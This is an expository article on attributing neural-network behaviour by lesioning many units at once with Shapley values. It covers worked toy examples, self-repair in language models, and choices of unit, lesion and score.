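# Attributing the behaviour of large neural networks by lesioning many units at once

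## What lesioning several units at once measures

Multi-unit lesioning is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An analyst disables several parts of a trained network at once, measures how well the damaged network does its task, and repeats this with many other combinations. The analyst then calculates from the results how much of the behaviour to credit to each part. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. People who study image classifiers and language models now use it too.

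A *unit* is any part of the network that the analyst disables or keeps as a whole. In a small network it may be a single neuron. In an image classifier it is often a filter, which responds to one visual pattern anywhere in the picture, and in a language model it is often an attention head, which carries information from one word to another. The choice of unit determines how many units there are to analyse. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, analysed a far larger network, the 56-billion-parameter language model Mixtral-8x7B, with only 256 units, because each unit was an entire expert, one of the large blocks of weights among which the model routes its words.

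A *lesion* (often called an "ablation") overrides a unit so that it no longer functions normally. The crudest method sets the unit's output to zero. Ghorbani and Zou instead fixed each filter's output at its average over a set of images, which stops information flowing through the filter but preserves the layer's average signal. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so their results apply to the network as training left it and don't show how well it could recover.

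The units the analyst disables together in one run form the *lesion set*, and the remaining units form the *intact set*. The *score* is a number measured on the lesioned network, such as its accuracy or the margin between its output for the right answer and its highest output for a wrong one. The score is the analysis's only measure of the behaviour. Attributing a behaviour to units means dividing the score among them, so that each unit has a value for how much it contributes. This value does not describe what the unit computes.

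Lesioning a unit directly tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Recording which units are active would take much less computation, but a unit can be active without the behaviour depending on it. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found that a unit's activity and its causal contribution differ because the rest of the network transforms the unit's signal on its way to the output.

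### Marginal contributions and their average

Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ units, and $v(S)$ for the score when the units in $S$ are intact and all the others are lesioned. As Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, observed, this makes a lesioning experiment equivalent to a coalitional game, the model with which game theorists study how a group should divide what its members earn together. The units are the players, an intact set is a coalition, and the score is what that coalition earns. The *marginal contribution* of unit $i$ to an intact set $S$ is the change in score when the analyst restores $i$ to it:

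$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

This number depends on $S$, sometimes completely. For example, a toy network with three units might score 1 if unit C and at least one of units A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. A and B could be two detectors for the same feature, with C as the only route from either of them to the output. Of the eight possible intact sets, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C} score 1 and the other five score 0. Restoring A when only C is intact raises the score from 0 to 1. Restoring A to any of the other three sets that lack it changes nothing, either because C is missing and no signal reaches the output, or because B already detects the feature.

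*Lost in translation*, a paper on causation in neuroscience, uses the philosophers' term "INUS condition", which describes A exactly. A is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors, here {A, C}, that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. A's contribution has no single value until one decides how to combine its marginal contributions to different intact sets.

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, combines them by averaging over orders. Start with every unit lesioned, restore the units one at a time, and record how much the score changes as each comes back. Do this for every possible order and average the changes for each unit. Three units have six orders:

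| Order of restoration | Change when A returns | Change when B returns | Change when C returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C gets the credit in the four orders where at least one detector returns before it. When C returns first, the credit goes to whichever of A and B returns next.

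Many orders place the same units before $i$, so one can group them and write the average as a sum over intact sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of unit $i$ and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the units before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. The only non-zero term for A is $S$ = {C}, with weight $1! \cdot 1!/3! = 1/6$. C has three non-zero terms, {A} and {B} with weight 1/6 each and {A, B} with weight 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

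Single-lesion analysis, also called leave-one-out, disables each unit alone in an otherwise intact network. It therefore uses only one of a unit's marginal contributions, the one to the set of all other units. In the toy network, disabling either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, while disabling C reduces the score from 1 to 0. The three effects are therefore 0, 0 and 1. An engineer who concluded from the two zeros that neither A nor B was needed, and removed both, would bring the score down to 0.

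A's Shapley value of 1/6 is an average, and the score does not change by 1/6 in any run of this network. A unit that always added 1/6 to the score would have the same Shapley value as A, although it would behave quite differently under lesioning.

### The four axioms

Another possible average gives equal weight to each of the four intact sets to which A can be restored, and does the same for B and C. This average, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, is 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 3/4 for C. These values add up to 5/4, although the network's score is 1. The argument for Shapley's weights is that only they satisfy four conditions, which *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) sets out as axioms.

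*Efficiency* requires the values to add up to the score of the intact network. Along any one order, the successive changes sum to the difference between the scores of the intact and fully lesioned networks. This difference equals the intact score when the fully lesioned network scores zero, as game theorists assume for the empty coalition. A fully lesioned classifier may still be right sometimes by chance, in which case the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Efficiency lets an analyst read a value as a share. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that averaged 337 points in an arcade game, so a unit with a Shapley value of 80 would account for a little under a quarter of its performance.

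*Symmetry* requires two units to receive equal values if they make the same marginal contribution to every intact set that contains neither of them. A and B meet this condition, so their values must be equal.

Under the *null player* axiom, a unit has a value of zero if restoring it never changes the score, whichever other units are intact. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. The converse does not hold, because a unit that raises the score in some intact sets and lowers it equally in others can also average zero.

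*Additivity* requires that if the score is the sum of two scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two. Suppose the toy network faces a second test item, on which it scores 1 whenever B is intact. The values for that item alone are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the values for the two items together are 1/6, 7/6 and 2/3. An analyst can therefore compute values example by example and add or average them later. Ghorbani and Zou describe hospitals that cannot share their test data but can each report the neurons' values on their own patients. The property covers only sums and multiples. For example, the values for a model's average log loss do not in general yield the values for its perplexity, which is an exponential of that loss.

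Shapley proved that exactly one way of dividing the score satisfies all four axioms. Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. In a network of two units, the single-lesion effects are 0 and 0 if either unit suffices, and 1 and 1 if both are required. Neither pair adds up to the score of 1. The three effects in the toy network add up to the score only by coincidence.

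The axioms began as conditions on a fair payment, and a neural network makes no payments, so it is debatable how strongly they support using the Shapley value here. Serrano regards additivity as the axiom with the least normative content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle. A later theorem by H. Peyton Young partly answers this concern. It replaces additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's marginal contributions, and the Shapley value is still the only solution. This is a more natural starting point for lesioning, because the experiment measures marginal contributions.

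The axioms are named and grouped differently across the literature. Shapley listed three, combining efficiency and the null player condition into a single "carrier" axiom, according to *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what most authors call efficiency.

Restoring a unit often raises the score, but it can also lower it, and a unit that lowers it in most intact sets gets a negative share. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with a laser and watched whether it still moved towards an attractive chemical. One pair, ASH, had a negative share, meaning that the worm did better on average without it. This result is plausible because other experiments have since linked ASH to avoiding toxic chemicals.

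### The cost of an exact answer

The formula requires the score of every intact set. Each unit is either intact or lesioned, so $n$ units have $2^n$ lesion sets, and each added unit doubles the number of runs. Three units need 8 runs and 20 units need 1,048,576, which would take twelve days at one second per run. At the same speed, 52 units, the number of areas on the classic Brodmann map of the human cortex, would take more than 140 million years. The 256 experts of Mixtral have about $10^{77}$ lesion sets. Hardware a thousand times faster would allow only about ten more units in the same time.

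Current analyses are much larger. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) gives Shapley values for all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. An exact calculation would need about $10^{212}$ lesion sets, so the paper uses an approximation based on pairs of heads.

Scoring units by multiple lesions is an older idea than large neural networks. Neuroscientists traditionally disabled one region at a time, even in the more careful design called double dissociation, where damage to one region impairs one behaviour and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) introduced an algorithm that estimated each element's contribution from a small set of lesions and could then predict the effect of lesioning several elements together.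 *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) instead defined the contributions as the values that best predict the results of multiple lesions, a method called functional contribution analysis. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) based the contributions on game theory. Its method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), estimates the Shapley values of a network's units from runs in which many units are lesioned together. The paper applied MSA to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, and to experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. The first versions still needed a measured or predicted score for every lesion set, a requirement the same group addressed in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis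 via the Shapley value*.

Analysts now avoid full enumeration by sampling, by fitting a surrogate model, or by using gradients. Because the Shapley value is an average over all orders, the average over a random sample of orders estimates it without bias, though every estimate has random error. One order of $n$ units takes at most $n+1$ runs and gives a marginal contribution for every unit, so a thousand orders of 256 units take roughly a quarter of a million runs.

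A *surrogate model* is a simple function fitted to predict the score from the list of lesioned units. The analyst performs some of the runs, predicts the rest with the function, and computes the values from the completed set. For the eight neuron pairs in the worm, Kaufman and colleagues had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Their predictor explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out results, depending on the chemical. Errors in single predictions partly cancel in the average, provided they are not all in the same direction.

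Gradients make most of the runs unnecessary. One forward and one backward pass through a network give the rate at which the score changes with each activation. Multiplying that rate by the change a lesion would make to the activation gives an estimate of the lesion's effect, for all units at once. *Attribution patching* applies this to one kind of intervention, replacing a unit's activation with the one it has on another input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes it among the methods it compares for ranking the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several gradient methods with masks trained to select which units to keep. Estimates from a single gradient can be inaccurate because the gradient describes very small changes around the network's present state, and a lesion is usually a large change.

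## When lesioning one unit at a time gives the wrong answer

A single-lesion analysis of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, takes 145 runs, with one for the intact model and one for each head. Estimating the heads' Shapley values from a thousand random orders takes up to 145,000. The extra runs are worthwhile only if single lesions would have given misleading results, which depends on how the units interact. In the three-unit toy network, A and B back each other up, so single lesions give both a score of zero. Single lesions can be just as misleading when units oppose each other.

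### A 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network played the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design the network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons, labelled with negative numbers, receive a compressed version of two frames of the screen, and six output neurons represent the six possible actions. The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 129 for the same network with its connection weights shuffled. It is weak compared with people, who average 1,652, but it plays well enough for a lesion to measurably lower its score.

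The researchers first silenced each neuron alone by disabling its connections, and collected 512 scores per lesion, each the average of 16 games. Silencing input neuron −1 or −9 hurt play badly, while silencing output neuron 0 made almost no difference. They then cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. This is odd, because silencing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with its 10 others. The weights were fixed throughout, so the network cannot have adapted to the larger lesion.

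MSA, with 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Among the connections, the self-loop mattered most under both MSA and single lesions. But MSA gave a large negative value to the connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0, which had appeared unimportant under single lesions.

The output neurons compete to determine the next action, and neuron 0 stands for "no action". Neuron −4 strongly excites neuron 0, but its self-loop inhibits it, which normally lets another output win. This is usually neuron 4, driven by input neuron −1. The activity of −1 and −4 is negatively correlated, so neuron 4 tends to weaken when neuron 0 receives more excitation. Without the self-loop, neuron 0 then wins and the player freezes. Cutting the input from −4 as well removes the excitation, so the inhibition is no longer necessary and play recovers.

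Scoring normal play as 1 and frozen play as 0 gives a simplified version of the experiment:

| Self-loop of neuron 0 | Input from −4 | Play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | Frozen | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | Normal | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | Normal | 1 |

The single-lesion effects are 1 for the self-loop and 0 for the input. The Shapley values average each connection's effect over the two orders of restoring them, starting with both cut. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring the self-loop then raises it back to 1. Restoring them in the other order leaves the score at 1 throughout. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for the self-loop and −1/2 for the input. The input's value is negative because the input does harm only when the self-loop is missing, which lesioning the input alone cannot reveal. The two values add up to zero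 because cutting both connections leaves play unchanged.

This mechanism explains the connections better than it explains why neuron 0 ranks first. Silencing the whole neuron always removes the self-loop and the input together, so its high value must come from lesion sets that also remove other neurons. Single lesions correctly showed that the otherwise intact network can do without neuron 0, but they don't measure the neuron's overall contribution.

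Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes. The first result alone would have seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking, making the mistake harder to notice.

MSA took about 1.1 million games here (about 70,000 lesion combinations at 16 games each), only roughly twice as many as lesioning every neuron and connection one at a time. The ratio was so low because the researchers had repeated each single-unit lesion thousands of times. A language model scored on a fixed set of prompts usually needs only one run per lesion, so the ratio of MSA runs to single-lesion runs is much higher.

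### The same paradox in brains

Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats that James Sprague published in 1966. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts how a large lesion at the back of the cortex on one side left a cat blind in the opposite half of its visual field. The cat partly recovered its sight when Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the first lesion. The superior colliculus is a midbrain structure that helps animals detect and turn towards visual targets.

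According to *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments*, the cortical lesion also deprives the colliculus on the same side of its normal cortical input and unbalances the two colliculi through a pathway that crosses the midline. Sprague hypothesised that the opposite colliculus inhibits the weakened one, and that removing the opposite colliculus lifts this inhibition. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi also restores some vision, which fits his hypothesis. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a similar interaction between whole hemispheres, in which damage to one allows the other to inhibit it more strongly. There is less evidence in people. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes one adult with a midbrain tumour whose neglect of the left visual field cleared up after damage to the colliculus on the side opposite the original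 lesion.

Brains also contain backups. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which lesions of the superior colliculus alone left visual detection unimpaired. Removing the primary visual cortex caused a deficit that faded over a month or two. Damaging both left the animals completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected. Someone who had lesioned only the colliculus would have concluded that it was irrelevant to detection.

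### A warning from a microprocessor

Testing every unit does not solve the problem if each is still tested alone. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest stopped one or two, so some transistors appeared to be specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, and are not specialised for any game.

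Fakhar and Hilgetag cite Jonas and Kording's study as a reason to lesion several units at once, but it only partly supports this. Jonas and Kording suggested that their lesions might have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, such as one repeated arithmetic operation. Lesioning several transistors at once would have revealed which ones back each other up, but not what any of them computes.

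### Self-repair in language models

In language models, the parts that remain after a lesion often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the predicted word's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). When they lesioned an attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower this logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

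Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes more than making up for the lost contribution. Some of the repair was a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, a model divides its internal signal by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the signal, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct contribution.

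Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how self-repair affects attribution in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used a standard test in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must supply "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Three "name-mover" heads normally write the right name to the output, yet lesioning all three lowers the score only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate, and their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Lesioning the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

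The amount of repair also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the same kind of test on six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They lesioned enough heads in each model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name. They then repeated the lesion while holding two groups of heads at their normal outputs. One group was the main backups, and the other was the "copy-suppression" heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict.

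| Model size (parameters) | Direct support removed | Fall in score | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models the score rose slightly after the lesion, so an analyst would have concluded that the heads were useless or mildly harmful. In the three largest, more than half of the loss reached the output. One reason is that copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so a lesion in the largest has less suppression to release. The last column shows that large models still compensate. These results come from one templated task, though the trend also appeared in a second model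 family. They don't show that single lesions are safe in much larger models.

"Self-repair" may be the wrong name for some of this. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reads this signal and subtracts $0.7x$. Lesioning the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Nothing took over the lost function, though the effect looks like repair because the logit fell by $0.7x$ less than the first component's direct contribution.

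In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied this signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite answer, rather than deleting it. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would have produced a bend in the response. If they are right, setting a neuron to zero, to its average or to a value from another prompt changes the signal by different and uncontrolled amounts, so the apparent repair depends on the type of lesion.

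Single lesions mislead in this case too, even though there is no backup. In Rushing and Nanda's example, lesioning one component at a time gives the first a score of $0.3x$ and the second a score of $-0.7x$. These scores sum to $-0.4x$, but the pair raises the logit by $0.3x$. The Shapley values are $0.65x$ and $-0.35x$, which sum to $0.3x$.

### When single lesions are enough

If a unit's marginal contribution is the same whichever other units are intact, its single-lesion effect equals its Shapley value, so there is no need to sample more lesion sets. Some units seem to come close to this. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that self-repair does not seem to affect induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. McGrath and colleagues found that lesioning one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged.

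Many analyses also don't need each unit's exact share of the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding the few units behind a behaviour only requires separating important units from unimportant ones. A handful of units usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them. Partial repair causes more errors with borderline units, and complete repair can still hide an important unit.

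For activation patching, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out when a component's effect depends little on the rest of the model. They call the dependent part the interaction, $\text{INT}$, and show that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\nabla^2\Psi$ measures the curvature of $\Psi$, the function from the model's internal state to the score. The interaction is small when the prompts are very similar, and zero when $\Psi$ is linear over the relevant range.

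An analyst can measure this interaction by patching in both directions and taking the difference between the two effects. One run puts the altered prompt's activation into the original prompt, and the other does the reverse. On a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task with larger changes to the prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

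Agreement for single heads does not guarantee that groups of heads behave additively. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the score fell by 3.68, less than when they patched only the 26 heads known to be involved. A larger lesion also did less damage in the Space Invaders network.

The distance between units can also matter. *Accordion* (2026) examines a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 11 and 15 together increased the prediction error by 16.49 units, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (16.32). Doing the same for the adjacent layers 7, 8 and 9 increased the error by 8.07, while their separate effects add up to 24.65. Single lesions therefore overstated the combined importance of these adjacent layers about three times, whereas backups cause single lesions to understate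 importance.

### Signs to check for

One extra run that disables all the units rated negligible in single-lesion tests can expose some backups. In the toy network, it would expose A and B. If the score falls sharply, the ratings cannot be trusted. If the score stays about the same, the units rated important may still have backups, because those units were intact during the test.

Those backups can be found by lesioning the top-rated units and then measuring every other unit again. Gong and colleagues' method does this, ranking units by how much their effect grows once the chosen set is gone. It takes 284 runs for GPT-2 small. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the starting set has to be right. With sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected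 by chance.

Opposition between units shows up differently from backup. Lesioning a part can lower the score more than lesioning the whole, as with neuron 0 and its self-loop, or a lesion can raise the score. A unit with a large direct effect on the output but a small lesion effect may have either a backup or an opponent, and lesioning it together with later units can help distinguish the two.

Disagreement between patching and lesioning is a weaker sign of redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, patching any one of several units can reverse a decision even though lesioning any one of them cannot. In the proof's example, the decision has a margin of 1 and each lesion removes only half of it. This looks like redundancy if the score records only the final decision, but the units' effects on the margin may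 be additive. Checking the margin itself avoids an unnecessary multi-unit analysis.

Whether single lesions are enough also depends on the purpose of the analysis. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can run without one head needs to lesion only that head. Someone who plans to remove twenty heads, or to divide the credit for a behaviour among them, should first lesion several groups and compare each group's joint effect with the sum of its units' individual effects. The groups should include units in adjacent layers and units that scored near zero, because the studies above found the largest errors there.

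## Choosing the units, the lesion and the score

Before the first run, an analyst must decide which parts of the network count as units, what replaces the output of a lesioned unit, and which metric to use. Any of these decisions can change the ranking of the units, but papers often leave the replacement value and the metric implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out.

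### Units and groups of units

Researchers have chosen units of very different sizes. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used the filters of two image classifiers and the weight-matrix rows of a third. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used single neurons in a small digit classifier and the experts in Mixtral.

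| Unit | What a lesion disables | Example | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number that a layer computes | Hidden layer of a digit classifier | 5 to 200 |
| Filter | The response to one visual pattern, anywhere in the picture | ResNet-50 | 22,720 |
| Attention head | One route for information between words | GPT-2 small | 144 |
| Expert | A large block of weights, for the words routed to it | Mixtral-8x7B | 256 |
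| Row of a weight matrix | The weights that compute one number | Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 82,944 |

Coarser units require less computation, but they also change the result of an analysis. Suppose an analyst of the three-unit example always lesions A and B together, as a single unit. The network now has two units, the pair and C, and scores 1 only if both are intact. Whichever is restored last gets all the credit, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. When A and B were separate units, they had 1/6 each. Grouping them therefore raises the detectors' combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers C's from 2/3 to 1/2, although the network is the same.

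The shares move because C gets the credit whenever at least one detector returns before it. With $k$ interchangeable detectors, C comes first in $1/(k+1)$ of the orders, so the detectors share $1/(k+1)$ of the credit. Nine detectors would share 1/10. If the network instead needed all $k$ parts as well as C, every unit would have the same value and the parts would total $k/(k+1)$. Dividing a component more finely therefore lowers its total when the pieces can substitute for one another, and raises it when every piece is necessary. This makes it risky to compare one attention head with a feed-forward layer divided into thousands of neurons. The division makes no difference only when the pieces' effects add up.

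Merging A with C instead would give that pair a value of 1 and B a value of 0, even though B can replace A. The analysis could not detect this backup because it would never lesion A while leaving C intact.

The simplest groups follow the architecture, such as all the filters in a layer. The analyst can fix them before seeing any results, and other people can reproduce them. Analysts can also group units that are used together. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, recorded which experts the router selects for the same word and how strongly both contribute. They found clusters of experts that work together, with pairwise terms that averaged a third the size of the single-expert terms. Such records may miss backups, because two experts that can replace each other need not be active on the same word.

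A third approach groups units by what they respond to. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found the 1% of activations that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used half of the sentence pairs to choose the group and the other half to test the lesion, because a group tested on the sentences used to find it could do well merely by fitting them. Zeroing the chosen groups lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random groups of the same size.

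Treating several parts as one unit hides differences between them. In the Space Invaders network, the self-loop of neuron 0 and the input from neuron −4 had simplified values of 1/2 and −1/2, but as one unit they would have a value of 0. In Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues found that removing one expert in an early layer cut average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%. Removing all seven other experts in that layer made no significant difference. If the units had been whole layers, this layer would have looked important, and the small effect of the seven experts would have gone unnoticed.

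Units can also be the connections between components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours in language models, scores a selection of parts by its distance from the full model's behaviour, averaged over selections of different sizes. A perfect match scores 0. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 with connections as units and 0.38 with whole components, while random selection scored 0.75. Some of the gap between connections and components arises because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections when it measures the size of a selection.

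### What to put in a lesioned unit's place

Zeroing is the simplest lesion, but zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. If a unit's output is always close to 5, later layers have learned to work with that 5, and zeroing takes it away. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output on input $x$ into two parts:

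$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of reference inputs and $\delta(x)$ is its variation around that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while replacing the output with its mean removes only $\delta(x)$.

The choice between zeroing and mean replacement matters little when $\mu$ is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which covers lesions to weights instead of activations, reports that replacing the weights with the mean of the whole matrix had almost the same effect as zeroing them, because that mean is tiny. A study's main finding may also hold under both lesions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their test with mean replacement, and lesioning the chosen groups again lowered accuracy more than lesioning random ones.

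Mean replacement requires a choice of reference inputs. It works well on a narrow task, where all the prompts share a template and the mean preserves what they have in common. On broader reasoning tasks, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean replacement often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so it used zeroing instead. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

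A mean can also be a value that the unit never takes, as when a unit that outputs either −1 or 1 averages 0. Resampling avoids this by inserting the unit's output on another, randomly chosen input, but the result can depend on how that value is drawn. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features, which are usually inactive units that a separate small network extracts from a model's activations. In GPT-2, features that the paper classes as shared made up 4% of the top 50 when it resampled every value, but 83% when it left inactive features at zero and resampled only the active ones.

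Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two ways in which a replacement does damage. It deletes what the unit knew about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call "spoofing". If a head normally passes on the name "Mary" and the analyst inserts its output from a prompt about Tom, the model loses "Mary" and receives "Tom". Only the first kind of damage reflects the unit's importance. To reduce the second, Li and Janson fixed the output at the constant that does the least harm:

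$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_a(x),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the unit fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The constant $a^*$ minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over inputs, and was found by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum.

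They tested this on the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling nearly six times as much and mean replacement three times as much. They also compared each lesion with counterfactual replacement, which substitutes the component's output from a matched prompt with different names. The optimal constant's ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

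Optimal ablation is much harder with many units, because the best constant for one unit depends on which others are lesioned. Li and Janson considered refitting the constants for every candidate set intractable, and a thousand random orders of 256 units would require up to a quarter of a million fits. Constants can be fitted once and reused, but they are then no longer optimal for every set. *MIB* fitted its constants in advance, and on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 they did no better than means (0.30 against 0.29). Counterfactual replacement did much better (0.03), but it had an advantage because the benchmark uses the same replacement in its test.

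Mean replacement is therefore a reasonable default for multi-unit work on a fixed task, with zeroing as a check. The ranking may not depend on the choice. When Shah and colleagues halved the outputs of a ResNet-18's filters instead of zeroing them, they got similar attributions, which also predicted the effects of zeroing.

### When the unit is an expert

In a model with experts, a router gives every expert a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). The few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the model adds up their outputs using weights based on those probabilities. Some models use the raw probabilities as weights, which add up to less than 1 for the selected experts, while others rescale them to add up to 1.

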